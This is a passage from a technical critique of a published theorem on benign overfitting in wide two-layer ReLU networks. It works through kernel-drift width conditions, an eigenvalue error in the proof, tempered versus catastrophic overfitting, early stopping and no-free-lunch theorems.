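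As the approximation proof showed, each neuron's weight vector moves a distance of at most 2√2/(λ_ε√(md)). A neuron switches on or off at an input x only if the plane perpendicular to its weight vector sweeps across x. When the weight vector turns through an angle θ, the plane sweeps over a fraction θ/π of the sphere. The weight vectors are long, so Park and colleagues can bound θ, in radians, by the distance moved.

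Let G_t(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. It changes only through the neurons that have switched at x, and each of these adds 1/m to the squared length of the change. Averaged over inputs, the squared change is therefore the average fraction of inputs on which a neuron has switched, which is at most 2√2/(πλ_ε√(md)). Since the kernel is an inner product of two gradients, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the squared drift of the operator by four times this average. With the constants rounded up, this gives

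‖H_t − H_0‖ ≤ 4/((md)^(1/4)·√(πλ_ε)).

Four times the drift must also stay below λ_ε. Solving for the number of weights gives

md ≥ 16⁴/(π²λ_ε⁶) ≈ 6,600/λ_ε⁶.

The distance travelled falls as 1/√m, and the drift falls as the square root of that distance. The drift therefore falls as 1/m^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many neurons.

### The widths in numbers

A linear target has λ_ε = 1/(4d). The condition becomes md ≥ 6,600·4⁶·d⁶, so the width must be at least 2.7×10⁷·d⁵. In 1,000 dimensions this is about 3×10²² neurons, each with 1,000 weights. At that width, each neuron switches between active and inactive on fewer than one input in a billion. A quadratic target has λ_ε ≈ 1/(πd²), so the width must be at least about 6.4×10⁶·d¹¹, or 6×10³⁹ neurons in 1,000 dimensions. For a target of even degree k, the required width grows as d^(6k−1).

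These figures assume that the approximation proof works as published. Under the repair described earlier, the kernel must stay within ελ_ε/39 of its limit, whereas the published condition lets it drift by up to λ_ε/4. The drift must therefore be smaller by a factor of 39/(4ε), which increases the required width by the fourth power of that factor, or about 9×10⁷ for ε = 0.1.

### Whether the conditions can hold together

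The theorem also has an upper limit on the width. To bound the angles, the proof needs every initial weight vector to have length at least √(d/2). A single vector is shorter than this with probability at most e^(−d/16), and adding up these probabilities over all m neurons leads to the condition

m ≤ (δ/6)·e^(d/16).

For δ = 0.1, the limit is 8 neurons in 100 dimensions and about 2×10²⁵ in 1,000. The drift condition for a linear target requires 2.7×10⁷·d⁵ neurons in d dimensions, which is within the limit only when d is about 880 or more.

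A further condition on width is far more demanding. The estimation proof goes back to time zero U times, and the drift of the kernel on the sample enters in almost every round. To keep the total small, the theorem requires

(6/(md)^(1/4))·Σ_u (8T_ε/d)^u/u! ≤ ε/14, with u running from 2 to U.

For a linear target, 8T_ε/d equals 64·log(2/ε). U must be large enough to include all the large terms, so the sum is close to e^(8T_ε/d) = (2/ε)⁶⁴. The condition becomes

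md ≥ (84/ε)⁴·(2/ε)²⁵⁶.

Even at ε = 1, the requirement is 84⁴·2²⁵⁶, or about 6×10⁸⁴ weights. In 1,000 dimensions the upper limit on width allows only about 2×10²⁸, so the theorem does not apply to linear targets in that dimension for any ε ≤ 1. At ε = 0.1 the requirement is about 6×10³⁴⁴ weights, and both conditions can be met only above roughly 12,600 dimensions. Park and colleagues describe the width for this case as m ≫ d⁵ because they treat T_ε/d as a constant.

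For quadratic targets the conditions conflict in every dimension. The proof needs n ≤ (δ/6)·e^(2d), because it limits, for each training input, how many neurons are close to switching. The condition on the sample size derived in the previous section is

n ≥ (28/ε)²·a·e^(2a), with a = (4/(dλ_ε))·log(2/ε).

With λ_ε = 1/(πd²), the exponent 2a is 8πd·log(2/ε), or about 25d·log(2/ε). For n to satisfy both conditions, this exponent must be less than 2d, so log(2/ε) must be below 0.08 and ε above 1.84. A network that outputs zero everywhere is already within a distance of 1 of any target the theorem allows, so the two conditions can't both hold at any useful accuracy.

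The same comparison works for any target. The exponent 2a is below 2d only if

λ_ε > 4·log(2/ε)/d²,

which is at least 2.7/d² when ε is below 1. The quadratic eigenvalue is only 0.32/d², and all the later ones are smaller. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers only targets within ε/4 of a constant plus a linear function, and those only in very high dimension.

Even then, the theorem's requirement that md exceed n·log n by a constant factor relies on the false claim noted earlier, that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K is at least n/(5d). Each diagonal entry of K is 1/2, so its n eigenvalues add up to n/2 and the smallest is at most 1/2. The claim is therefore false whenever n exceeds 2.5d, and the theorem's sample sizes are far above that. The proof bounds K from below by a quarter of the matrix of inner products x_i·x_j, but that matrix has rank at most d, so its smallest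 eigenvalue is zero once n exceeds d.

The upper limits on m and n are easy to remove. The drift depends on the average over neurons, so a few short weight vectors have little effect on it. In 1,000 dimensions, their expected share is below 10⁻²⁷. The upper limit on n disappears if the permitted number of neurons close to switching grows slowly with log n. The exponential lower limits are harder to remove because they arise in the same way as the exponential in the sample-size condition.

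### How much of the width is necessary

Most of the dependence on d in the drift condition comes from loose inequalities. A simpler argument bounds how far the weights move. Along gradient flow, the risk falls at the rate ‖dW/dt‖², and by at most ‖f*‖² ≤ 1 in total. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the squared distance that the whole weight matrix moves by time T is therefore at most T, so a typical neuron moves at most √(T/m). This holds without any assumption about the kernel, which makes the induction over time unnecessary.

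The published proof also loses a factor of √d by using the distance a weight vector travels in place of the change in its angle. A weight vector has length about √d, so its angle changes by only about √(T/(md)), and its neuron switches between active and inactive on a fraction q = √(T/(md))/π of the inputs.

The last loss is in the Cauchy–Schwarz step for the kernel, which ignores the fact that an input on the sphere has only a small component in any one direction. Take a function g of length 1 and compare the averages of G_t(x)·g(x) and G_0(x)·g(x) over inputs. Each has length at most 1/√(2d), and their difference has length at most √(2q/d). The drift is the largest difference between their squared lengths, over all such g, so it is at most

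√(2q/d)·(2/√(2d)) = 2√q/d.

Requiring four times this to be below λ_ε, and setting T = T_ε, gives

m ≥ 830·log(2/ε)/(dλ_ε)⁵.

For a linear target, dλ_ε is 1/4, so the width required by the drift does not depend on the input dimension d. At ε = 0.1, this width is about 2.5 million neurons.

The random draw also requires a minimum width, which can be lowered too. Averaging the squared error over all pairs of inputs, instead of bounding the worst pair, gives a root-mean-square difference of at most 1/√(2md) between H_0 and H. Four times this is below λ_ε when m ≥ 8/(dλ_ε²), or 128d for a linear target. These estimates treat all neurons as typical and cover only the run on unlimited data. They also use the published tolerance for the drift, so at ε = 0.1 the repair to the approximation proof would multiply the 2.5 million by the same factor of 9×10⁷.

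Some width is unavoidable for as long as the on–off pattern of the neurons stays frozen. The network can then produce only combinations of the functions 1{w_j(0)·x > 0}·x_i, one for each weight. Half the neurons start as copies of the other half and add nothing new, so these functions span at most md/2 dimensions. The random weights have no preferred direction, so the counting argument for samples applies again, with md/2 in place of n. For targets made of the D_k patterns of degree k,

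average excess risk ≥ 1 − md/(2D_k).

D_k is close to d^k/k!, so the width must grow at least as fast as d^(k−1). The table compares the three figures for 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, which corresponds to an excess risk of 0.01.

| Degree of the target | Published drift condition | Drift estimate above | Minimum by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7×10²² | 2.5×10⁶ | 2 |
| 2 | 6.4×10³⁹ | 7.6×10²⁰ | 990 |
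| 4 | 1.0×10⁷⁴ | 2.4×10⁴⁹ | 8.3×10⁷ |

The gap between the last two columns is still very large for quadratic targets. The drift estimate is sufficient for one proof technique, and the count is a minimum that may not be enough, so neither gives the true requirement.

### Other width results

Early theorems on wide networks covered only fitting the training examples, and the width they required grew with the number of examples, n. According to Su and Yang, Du and co-workers required on the order of n⁶ neurons, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi on the order of n². Both results allow arbitrary labels, so the kernel must stay accurate down to the smallest eigenvalue of K/n, which is at most 1/(2n).

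Su and Yang lowered the requirement to order n·log n neurons. Their result applies at a fixed dimension to noiseless targets that lie in finitely many eigenspaces, and the training error is of order 1/√n instead of zero. Their bound on the random draw also needs to hold only for the n² pairs of training inputs, so it is √(log(4n²/δ)/m). They use the same paired initialisation as Park and colleagues, and say that other initialisations might raise the requirement to n², though perhaps only because of their analysis.

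Counting weights instead of neurons suggests that much smaller networks are enough. Fitting n labels with the linearised network means solving n equations in md unknowns, so for arbitrary labels md must be at least n. Montanari and Zhong proved that this is also sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. Their simulations used 20-dimensional inputs, random ReLU features and noisy labels from a target with parts of degree 1, 2 and 4. The kernel matrix stopped being singular and the training error dropped to zero almost exactly where the number of weights passed n.

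The test error was highest near that threshold. It fell as either the number of weights or the number of examples increased, and with enough weights it levelled off at the error of the infinite-width kernel. In the linearised model, having many more weights than examples is therefore enough to make the error from the random draw negligible. This model has no drift because its features are fixed. Montanari and Zhong also trained an actual two-layer network on a linear target. With a suitable initialisation, its test error closely matched that of kernel regression, so the kernel description can be accurate at widths that are practical to compute.

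Classification can need less width than regression, because the network only has to get the sign of each label right. *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies ReLU networks with L layers on two well-separated classes, with a fraction η of the labels flipped. If the network's slope stays bounded, the test error is at most η plus a term that shrinks exponentially in n². This bound fails with probability of order nL²·exp(−c·m·ω^(2/3)·L) for some constant c, where ω can be as large as order L^(−9/2)·(log m)^(−3). At that value of ω, the probability becomes small once the width m exceeds L²·log(nL²) by a factor of order (log m)², so the required width grows with n only as a power of log n. However, the paper's guarantee of zero training error still requires a width polynomial in n and L. The low-width guarantee also depends on the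 separation between the classes, which has no counterpart in regression with an arbitrary target.

Recent regression results have reduced the required sample size more clearly than the required width. The theorem of El Khoury and colleagues needs only a width polynomial in n, so it avoids the exponential conditions of Park and colleagues. In *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, Yang and Li (2026) reduced the number of samples needed to learn a polynomial of degree k to order d^k/ε. Here ε is the excess risk itself and must be at most of order d^(−k). An earlier result needed d^k/ε² samples at such accuracies.

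In their network, unlike the standard one, each neuron contributes an extra feature with its own trainable weight. The feature equals 1 if the neuron was active on x at initialisation and 0 otherwise. This makes every eigenvalue of the kernel positive, so the network can learn odd patterns of degree 3 and above without biases. During training, a projection keeps the predictor close to a subspace with only about d^k dimensions, which limits how much noise it can fit. If the on–off pattern stays frozen, the counting argument still applies with d + 1 weights per neuron instead of d, so a general polynomial of degree k still needs at least about d^(k−1)/k! neurons.

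## What fitting the noise costs

If training never stops, a network in the kernel regime eventually fits every label, including the noise. Of the many functions that fit the labels, gradient flow from zero reaches the one with the smallest kernel norm ‖f‖_H. Kernel ridge regression approaches the same function as its penalty λ goes to zero, so statisticians call it the ridgeless solution. The overfitting error compares this solution with the network stopped at the best time, and it depends mainly on the noise level and how quickly the eigenvalues fall.

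### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by how their risk changes as the number of examples grows. Overfitting is benign if the risk approaches σ², the noise variance, which no predictor can beat. It is tempered if the risk settles at a finite value above σ², and catastrophic if the risk grows without limit. In classification, where the error rate cannot exceed 1, overfitting is catastrophic if the predictor becomes no better than random guessing.

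Copying the label of the nearest training input is a tempered method that can be understood without kernel theory. With enough data, the nearest input is very close, so the copied label almost equals the target at the new input plus the neighbour's noise. The excess risk therefore tends to σ² as the number of examples grows. A benign method has to confine the effect of each noisy label to a tiny neighbourhood of its input, as with the narrow spikes described earlier. Fitting a polynomial with as many coefficients as examples is catastrophic because the curve swings wildly between the points.

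These definitions concern a limit, so they don't classify a single trained network. They also compare the risk with σ², which doesn't separate two reasons the risk can stay above σ². The method may have fitted the noise, or it may have been unable to learn the target anyway.

### Where the noise goes

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when interpolation is benign for linear regression with more coordinates than examples. Kernel regression has this form if the coordinates of an input x are the values √λ_l·φ_l(x). The proof assumes that the coordinates are independent, which is not true of the patterns on a sphere.

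They describe the eigenvalues beyond the first k by two effective ranks:

r_k = (Σ_{l>k} λ_l)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{l>k} λ_l)²/(Σ_{l>k} λ_l²).

The ranks r_k and R_k both measure roughly how many eigenvalues contribute substantially to the tail's sum. If the tail consists of p equal eigenvalues, both ranks equal p, and if a single eigenvalue dominates it, both are close to 1. In general, R_k lies between r_k and r_k².

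Let k* be the first k for which r_k exceeds a certain constant times n. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the noise adds an amount of order

σ²·(k*/n + n/R_k*)

to the expected excess risk, with matching upper and lower bounds up to constants. If k* is larger than a certain fraction of n, the excess risk stays above a fixed multiple of σ². The first term is the usual price of fitting k* patterns to noisy data. The second is the price of storing the rest of the noise in the tail.

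*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) discusses an example that shows how the tail can fit noise with little effect on predictions elsewhere. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 patterns with eigenvalue 1 and 100,000 "junk" patterns with eigenvalue 1/100,000. The junk part of the kernel is close to 1 when an input is compared with itself, because the 100,000 small terms add up. For two different inputs, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about 1/√100,000, or 0.003. The regression can therefore use the junk patterns to change its prediction at one training input while hardly changing it anywhere else. At a new input, the 1,000 fitted noise values contribute a variance of about 1,000·σ²/100,000 = 0.01σ², where the factor 1,000/100,000 is the term n/R_k.

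The junk patterns also reduce overfitting along the 10 useful ones. On the training set they add roughly the identity to the kernel matrix, as a ridge penalty does. Ridgeless regression with such a kernel is therefore regularised even without an explicit penalty.

For an infinite list of eigenvalues that does not change with n, this requires very slow decay. Bartlett and colleagues showed that eigenvalues of the form l^(−α)·log^(−β)(l+1) are benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, which is barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. Even then, k*/n shrinks only like 1/log n. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain if the number of coordinates may grow with n. The eigenvalues can then fall exponentially, provided that every coordinate also has the same small amount of extra variance. In that case, the number of coordinates must grow faster than n, and the total extra variance must be small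 compared with n but not exponentially small.

### The cost of overfitting as a ratio

Zhou and colleagues define the cost of overfitting as the risk of the ridgeless solution divided by the risk of ridge regression with the best possible λ. They use this ratio to separate the harm done by the noise from the difficulty of the target. They start from an approximate formula for the risk that several groups had derived, partly by methods from statistical physics. The formula treats the coordinates of an input as independent Gaussian numbers.

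In the notation used so far, the formula first needs the level μ at which the effective dimension equals the number of examples:

N(μ) = Σ_l λ_l/(λ_l + μ) = n.

This μ is the built-in penalty of ridgeless regression. The regression recovers the fraction p_l = λ_l/(λ_l + μ) of pattern l, and its risk is approximately

A·[Σ_l (1 − p_l)²·c_l² + σ²], with A = 1/(1 − (1/n)·Σ_l p_l²).

The fractions p_l always add up to n, so A depends on how evenly they are spread. If very many patterns each contribute a small fraction, the sum of their squares is negligible and A is close to 1. If about n patterns each contribute nearly 1, the sum of squares is close to n and A is very large.

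Zhou and colleagues prove that the cost of overfitting is at most A. An explicit penalty λ raises μ, which increases the expression in square brackets, and the factor in front of the brackets is never below 1. The risk of the best ridge regression is therefore at least the value of that expression for the ridgeless solution, which is the ridgeless risk divided by A. If the target is zero, the best penalty is infinite, the best risk is σ² and the cost equals A exactly, so no smaller bound holds for every target.

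Because A does not depend on the target, the bound applies even to targets that the kernel cannot learn. For the target sign(x_1x_2x_3) and a network without biases, the best-regularised predictor is zero everywhere. The cost of overfitting can be close to 1 here because even the best-regularised predictor has learned nothing about the target, so a low cost does not imply a low excess risk. The cost is also a ratio of two risks that both include the noise, so it can be close to 1 even when interpolation raises the excess risk a lot. If the best excess risk is 0.001 and σ² is 0.1, a cost of 1.05 means that interpolation makes the excess risk about six times as large.

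Zhou and colleagues proved, within the Gaussian approximation, that for a fixed spectrum with infinitely many positive eigenvalues, overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive number and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For eigenvalues e^(−l), r_k is always 1.58, so k/r_k grows without limit and overfitting is catastrophic.

### Why ReLU kernels are tempered

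For eigenvalues l^(−b), the tail beyond k sums to about k^(1−b)/(b − 1), so r_k is about k/(b − 1) and k/r_k tends to b − 1. Mallinar and colleagues had already found that the risk in this tempered case tends to bσ².

One can check their value with a single integration by parts. For large n, the sums over l become integrals. Let I_1 be the integral of 1/(1 + μl^b) over l from zero to infinity, which approximates the sum of the p_l, and let I_2 be the integral of its square. Integrating I_1 by parts gives

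I_1 = b·∫ μl^b/(1 + μl^b)² dl = b·(I_1 − I_2),

because μl^b/(1 + μl^b)² is the difference between 1/(1 + μl^b) and its square. Hence I_2/I_1 = 1 − 1/b. Since I_1 = n, the factor is A = 1/(1 − (1 − 1/b)) = b. As n grows, the unlearned part of the target vanishes if the target has no weight on patterns with eigenvalue zero, and the risk tends to bσ².

The two-layer ReLU kernel on the sphere has b = d/(d − 1), as found earlier. Its limiting excess risk is therefore (b − 1)σ² = σ²/(d − 1), which is half the noise variance in 3 dimensions, 11% in 10 dimensions and 1% in 100. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖/w) for some width w, has eigenvalues that decay at the same rate on the sphere. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of l, and without a penalty this kernel overfits catastrophically.

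Mallinar and colleagues tested these predictions on inputs from the unit sphere in 5, 10 and 15 dimensions. The labels were pure noise with variance 1, so the correct prediction was zero everywhere. As the sample size grew, the Gaussian kernel with a fixed penalty was benign, the Laplace kernel without a penalty was tempered, and the Gaussian kernel without a penalty was catastrophic. They know of no common kernel in a fixed dimension whose eigenvalues fall slowly enough for regression without a penalty to be benign.

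### One dimension: stopping early against training to the end

The clearest result about trained networks is for inputs on a line. In *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on R*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks with biases in which every weight is trainable. They proved that the l-th eigenvalue of the kernel on [0, 1] shrinks like l^(−2), and that a wide enough network stays close to kernel regression simultaneously at all inputs and training times. Earlier proofs covered only one input at a time.

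If the target has finite kernel norm and training stops at a time proportional to n^(2/3), the excess risk is at most of order n^(−2/3) with high probability. This rate is the best possible and matches the exponent b/(b+1) for b = 2.

If training continues, the rate is lost entirely. For n equally spaced inputs with Gaussian noise, Lai and colleagues proved that after training time of order n²·log n, the network nearly coincides with the line segments joining neighbouring data points, with a largest gap of order √(log n)/n². They conclude that the excess risk stays above a positive constant that depends on the noise.

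The constant is 2σ²/3, the average variance of the interpolated noise. At a fraction u of the way from one input to the next, this noise is (1 − u)·ξ_1 + u·ξ_2, where ξ_1 and ξ_2 are the noise values at the two inputs. Its variance is σ²·((1 − u)² + u²), which averages to 2σ²/3 over u between 0 and 1. Going from 1,000 to a million examples therefore leaves the interpolating network with an excess risk of about 0.67σ², while the bound for the early-stopped network falls by a factor of 100.

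This calculation also tests the Gaussian approximation. The value 2σ²/3 does not depend on how the inputs are spaced, since u is uniform between any two neighbours. In one dimension, the Laplace kernel approaches linear interpolation as n grows, and its eigenvalues fall like l^(−2). The formula bσ² therefore predicts an excess risk of σ², which is 50% too high. Here the approximation correctly identifies the type of overfitting but not its exact size. Mallinar and colleagues recommend checking the assumption for each kernel.

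Other negative results hold in any fixed dimension d. Lai and colleagues cite Rakhlin and Zhai's proof that interpolation with the Laplace kernel cannot approach the target on noisy data, even if the kernel's width adapts to the training set. They also cite an extension to kernels whose norm measures s derivatives, for s between d/2 and 3d/4. Rakhlin and Zhai's lower bound shrinks as the dimension grows, so it does not rule out nearly harmless overfitting in high dimension.

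### High dimension: the cost at realistic sample sizes

In the positive results, the dimension d grows with the sample size n. Zhou and colleagues consider kernels that depend only on x·x', with inputs uniform on a sphere and n growing like d^q. If q is not a whole number, the cost of overfitting tends to 1. There are far fewer than n patterns of degree below q, so fitting them adds little error. There are far more than n patterns of higher degree, and these can store the noise as the junk patterns did.

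The formula for A gives the size of the effect for the two-layer ReLU kernel in 100 dimensions. The 100 linear patterns each have eigenvalue 0.0025, and the 5,049 quadratic ones each have eigenvalue about 3.15×10⁻⁵. Together with the constant, they account for 0.411 of the trace of 0.5, leaving 0.089 for patterns of degree 4 and above.

With n = 1,000, the equation N(μ) = n has the solution μ = 2.54×10⁻⁴. The contributions to N(μ) are:

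- linear patterns: 100·0.908 = 91,
- quadratic patterns: 5,049·0.110 = 557,
- degree 4 and above: 0.089/μ = 351,
- the constant: 1.

The squares of the recovered fractions add up to 100·0.908² + 5,049·0.110² + 1 = 82.4 + 61.1 + 1 ≈ 145. Patterns of degree 4 and above add almost nothing, because each has a tiny p_l. The factor is A = 1/(1 − 0.145) = 1.17. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

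| Examples, n | Largest possible cost of overfitting, A |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.17 |
| 7,000 | 1.35 |
| 100,000 | 1.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.09 |

Fitting the noise adds more error when n is comparable to the number of patterns of some degree, because the regression then partly fits a large group of patterns that are still too few for the noise to spread harmlessly among them. The effect can be severe. If a kernel has only γn patterns, all with equal eigenvalues, A is γ/(γ − 1), which is 11 when γ = 1.1. In the ReLU kernel, the patterns of higher degree reduce the peak in A to 1.35 near n = 5,049, the number of quadratic patterns. There is no peak near n = d³, or 1,000,000, because the cubic patterns have eigenvalue zero.

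In 100 dimensions, interpolation with this kernel raises the risk by at most about a third at any of these sample sizes, and usually by much less. The fixed-dimension limit, 1 + 1/99, applies only to far larger samples. In both results, the increase in risk for ReLU kernels never vanishes in a fixed dimension, but it becomes small when the dimension is high. The figures rely on the Gaussian approximation, which was 50% off for the excess risk in one dimension. Zhou and colleagues report that its predictions agree very well with kernel regression on real data sets.

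### Does the network in the benign-overfitting theorem fit the noise?

Park and colleagues present their result as the first proof of benign overfitting for ReLU networks of finite width and arbitrary regression functions. Their claim that the network overfits relies on bounding the training error by exp(−t/(4d)), which is at most ε²/4 at time T_ε. If the bound held and the noise variance were larger than ε²/4, the network would have fitted some of the noise by then.

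The previous section showed that the bound assumes the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K is at least n/(5d), which is impossible once n > 2.5d. The mistake comes from applying a standard theorem on the smallest singular value of X, the n × d matrix of inputs. When n > d, the theorem bounds the smallest eigenvalue of the d × d matrix XᵀX, but the proof requires a bound for the n × n matrix XXᵀ.

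Even the conditions for the training-error bound alone require more than 2.5d examples. One of them is

√n − C√d ≥ (2/√5)·√n,

where C is the constant from the singular-value theorem. Solving for n gives n ≥ 90·C²·d. For random inputs the smallest singular value of √d·X is typically close to √n − √d, so C cannot be much below 1. Wherever this condition holds, the bound on the eigenvalue therefore fails.

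Making the network wider or letting its weights move further does not help. Each diagonal entry of the actual network's kernel matrix is the fraction of neurons active on that input, which is at most 1, so the smallest eigenvalue is also at most 1. The proof needs that eigenvalue to stay above n/(16d) throughout training, which no network of this form can satisfy once n > 16d.

### How much of the noise remains

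A wrong proof can still have a true conclusion, so it is worth calculating the training error directly. In the linearised model the differences between labels and predictions start at y, the vector of labels, and at time t they equal exp(−2Kt/n)·y. The training error is therefore

(1/n)·yᵀ·exp(−4Kt/n)·y.

Write each label as the target plus noise of variance σ², and average over the noise while keeping the inputs fixed. The cross terms vanish. The target contributes an amount that is never negative, and the noise contributes

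σ²·(1/n)·Σ_j exp(−4k_j t/n),

where k_1, …, k_n are the eigenvalues of K. This is σ² times an average of exponentials. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The average of the k_j is 1/2, which gives

expected training error at time t ≥ σ²·exp(−2t/n).

If the noise variance differs between inputs, the same argument applied to each diagonal entry of exp(−4Kt/n) gives the same bound, where σ² is now the average variance.

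The rate 2/n shrinks as the data set grows, whereas the published rate 1/(4d) does not. For any positive noise level and any n above 8d, the lower bound eventually exceeds the published upper bound. This happens because each example has a weight of only 1/n in the training error, so the flow needs time of order n to fit the noise particular to that example. It learns a linear target much sooner because all the examples push in the same direction.

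In the earlier example of a linear target in 100 dimensions, with ε = 0.1, σ² = 0.01 and T_ε of about 2,400, the published bound on the training error at time T_ε is 0.0025.

| Examples, n | Source of the sample size | Smallest share of the noise still unfitted, exp(−2T_ε/n) | Expected training error at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,600 | Effective-dimension estimate | 61% | 0.0061 |
| 1.1×10⁷ | Contraction argument | 99.96% | 0.0100 |
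| 1.6×10⁴⁸ | Published condition | Almost exactly 100% | 0.0100 |

All three lower bounds exceed 0.0025. With 1.1×10⁷ examples, fitting half of the noise would take time at least (n/2)·log 2, or 3.8 million, about 1,600 times T_ε.

The theorem on benign overfitting makes only the weaker claim that the training error is at most ε. A network that ignores the noise can satisfy this if σ² is well below ε. If σ² is larger than ε, the claim is false for large n. For example, suppose the target is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the sign of x_1, and the noise is plus or minus 0.5. The labels then stay between −1 and 1 and σ² is 0.25, but the expected training error at T_ε is close to 0.25 or higher, not below 0.1.

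Subject to the repairs and restrictions in the previous sections, the theory shows that a wide network has a small excess risk if training stops early, at T_ε. This conclusion does not depend on having fitted the noise, since the estimation proof needs only that the training error never rises. Park and colleagues say that their theory does not cover the flow on unlimited data beyond the period their approximation theorem allows. The table suggests that training on to interpolation would do little harm in high dimension, so benign overfitting may well occur in these networks, but a proof would have to cover training times of order n or longer.

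### Evidence from trained networks

Experiments with practical networks mostly resemble the tempered case. Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels and trained on 5,000 to 40,000 images until the network fitted every label. More flipped labels led to more errors on correctly labelled test images. As the number of training images grew, the test error levelled off above zero.

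Mallinar and colleagues also compared stopping early with training to the end. On a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits, with 1,000 to 60,000 examples, a fully connected network trained for one pass through the data approached zero test error despite the noise, but the same architecture trained to interpolation did not. Wide ResNets behaved the same way on pictures of house numbers. When a few labels were wrong, a three-layer network trained to interpolation failed to learn even a constant label for inputs on the sphere in ten dimensions. These data sets are of moderate size, as they acknowledge, and no finite experiment can establish a limit. But because the architecture was the same at both stopping times, the difference in results is good evidence that the late phase of training causes the damage.

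Lai and colleagues suggest that some reports of benign overfitting really describe early stopping. In classification, experimenters often stop once the network classifies every training image correctly, which can happen long before the loss reaches zero. To test this, they trained a network of 10,000 neurons on 100 points in a three-dimensional cube with eight classes, and replaced each label with a random one with probability 0, 0.3 or 0.6. With clean labels, the network reached full training accuracy close to the best stopping time and lost almost no test accuracy. The gap between the two times grew with the share of random labels. AlexNet, an image classifier, showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. The clean-label result is weak evidence about fitting noise, because those labels had none, but the trend with random labels supports the explanation.

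In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) study whether fitting irregular examples can be useful. Theory predicts that overfitting turns abruptly from benign to harmful when the noise is too strong relative to the useful features, but they argue that this rarely happens in practice because the noise differs between classes. In their model, a network can learn features from the noise that improve its accuracy on rare kinds of example. Their result is about classification with noise that carries information about the class, whereas the label noise considered here averages to zero at every input.

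Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, treat random labels as facts worth remembering. Most labels in their model follow a simple rule, the sign of a linear function, and the rest are random. They ask when one predictor can both apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels, as the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension. For kernel ridge regression, many kernels achieve the lowest possible error on new inputs once the penalty is tuned, but far fewer do so while also recalling every random label. For the other kernels, the best penalty is positive, so interpolation raises the error on new inputs even though the dimension is high. On a version of the task built from CIFAR-10, the trade-off persisted for fixed kernels, but features learned by deeper networks reduced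 it substantially, improving generalisation with no loss of recall.

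## What no-free-lunch theorems imply for these guarantees

Classical no-free-lunch theorems show that no method can learn well from limited data unless it favours some targets over others. Park and colleagues cite this principle twice to explain why their theorem, which covers every bounded target, may need enormous samples, widths and training times. They are right that no single sample size can work for every target, but this does not justify the sizes their theorem requires for particular targets.

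### Averages over every possible target

Wolpert published the best-known no-free-lunch result in 1996, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) restate it in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. There are finitely many possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner is any fixed rule that turns a training sample into a predictor. Every learner has an average error rate of exactly 1/2 on the inputs missing from its sample, when the average is taken over all possible labellings with equal weight.

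The proof in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses only counting. Suppose there are M inputs and the sample contains n of them. Then 2^(M−n) labellings agree with the sample. At any unseen input, half of these assign the label 1 and half assign 0. The learner sees the same sample whichever labelling is true, so it makes the same prediction and is wrong for exactly half of the labellings. The error rate is still 1/2 after averaging over the unseen inputs and the possible training labels.

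In their example, the inputs and labels are the numbers 0 to 18, and each of the three sample inputs, 4, 8 and 11, has itself as its label. About 288 quintillion functions fit this sample, and exactly one nineteenth of them assign any given label to 0. Most people would guess that 0 has the label 0, but the cubic x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taken modulo 19, fits the sample just as well and gives 0 the label 9.

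Sterkenburg and Grünwald caution that the theorem need not hold for other ways of measuring error, and for squared error it changes form. Let the target be 1 or −1 at each input, with all patterns of signs counted equally. A prediction p at an unseen input then has an average squared error of

((p − 1)² + (p + 1)²)/2 = 1 + p².

Learners are no longer equivalent, because predicting zero at every unseen input gives the lowest average error, and any extrapolation increases it.

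### A hard target for every learner

Wolpert's theorem averages over targets, whereas the version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's 2014 textbook shows that each learner has at least one bad target. If the number of training examples, n, is at most half the number of possible inputs, then for every learner there is a distribution of inputs, labelled by a fixed function, on which its expected error is at least 1/4. Another learner, which always outputs that function, makes no errors on the same distribution.

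The proof of this uses 2n equally likely inputs. A sample of n leaves at least half of them unseen, and by Wolpert's argument the average error on those is 1/2. The average error over all inputs and labellings is therefore at least 1/4, so the learner's error must be at least 1/4 for some labelling.

The same construction works for regression on the sphere. If the sphere is divided into 2n cells of equal size and the target is 1 or −1 on each, then for any learner, some choice of signs gives an expected excess risk of at least 1/2. Predicting zero everywhere gives an excess risk of 1. If every cell that contains x also contains −x, the target is even, so the network without biases can learn it given enough data. Restricting the theorem of Park and colleagues to targets their network can represent therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

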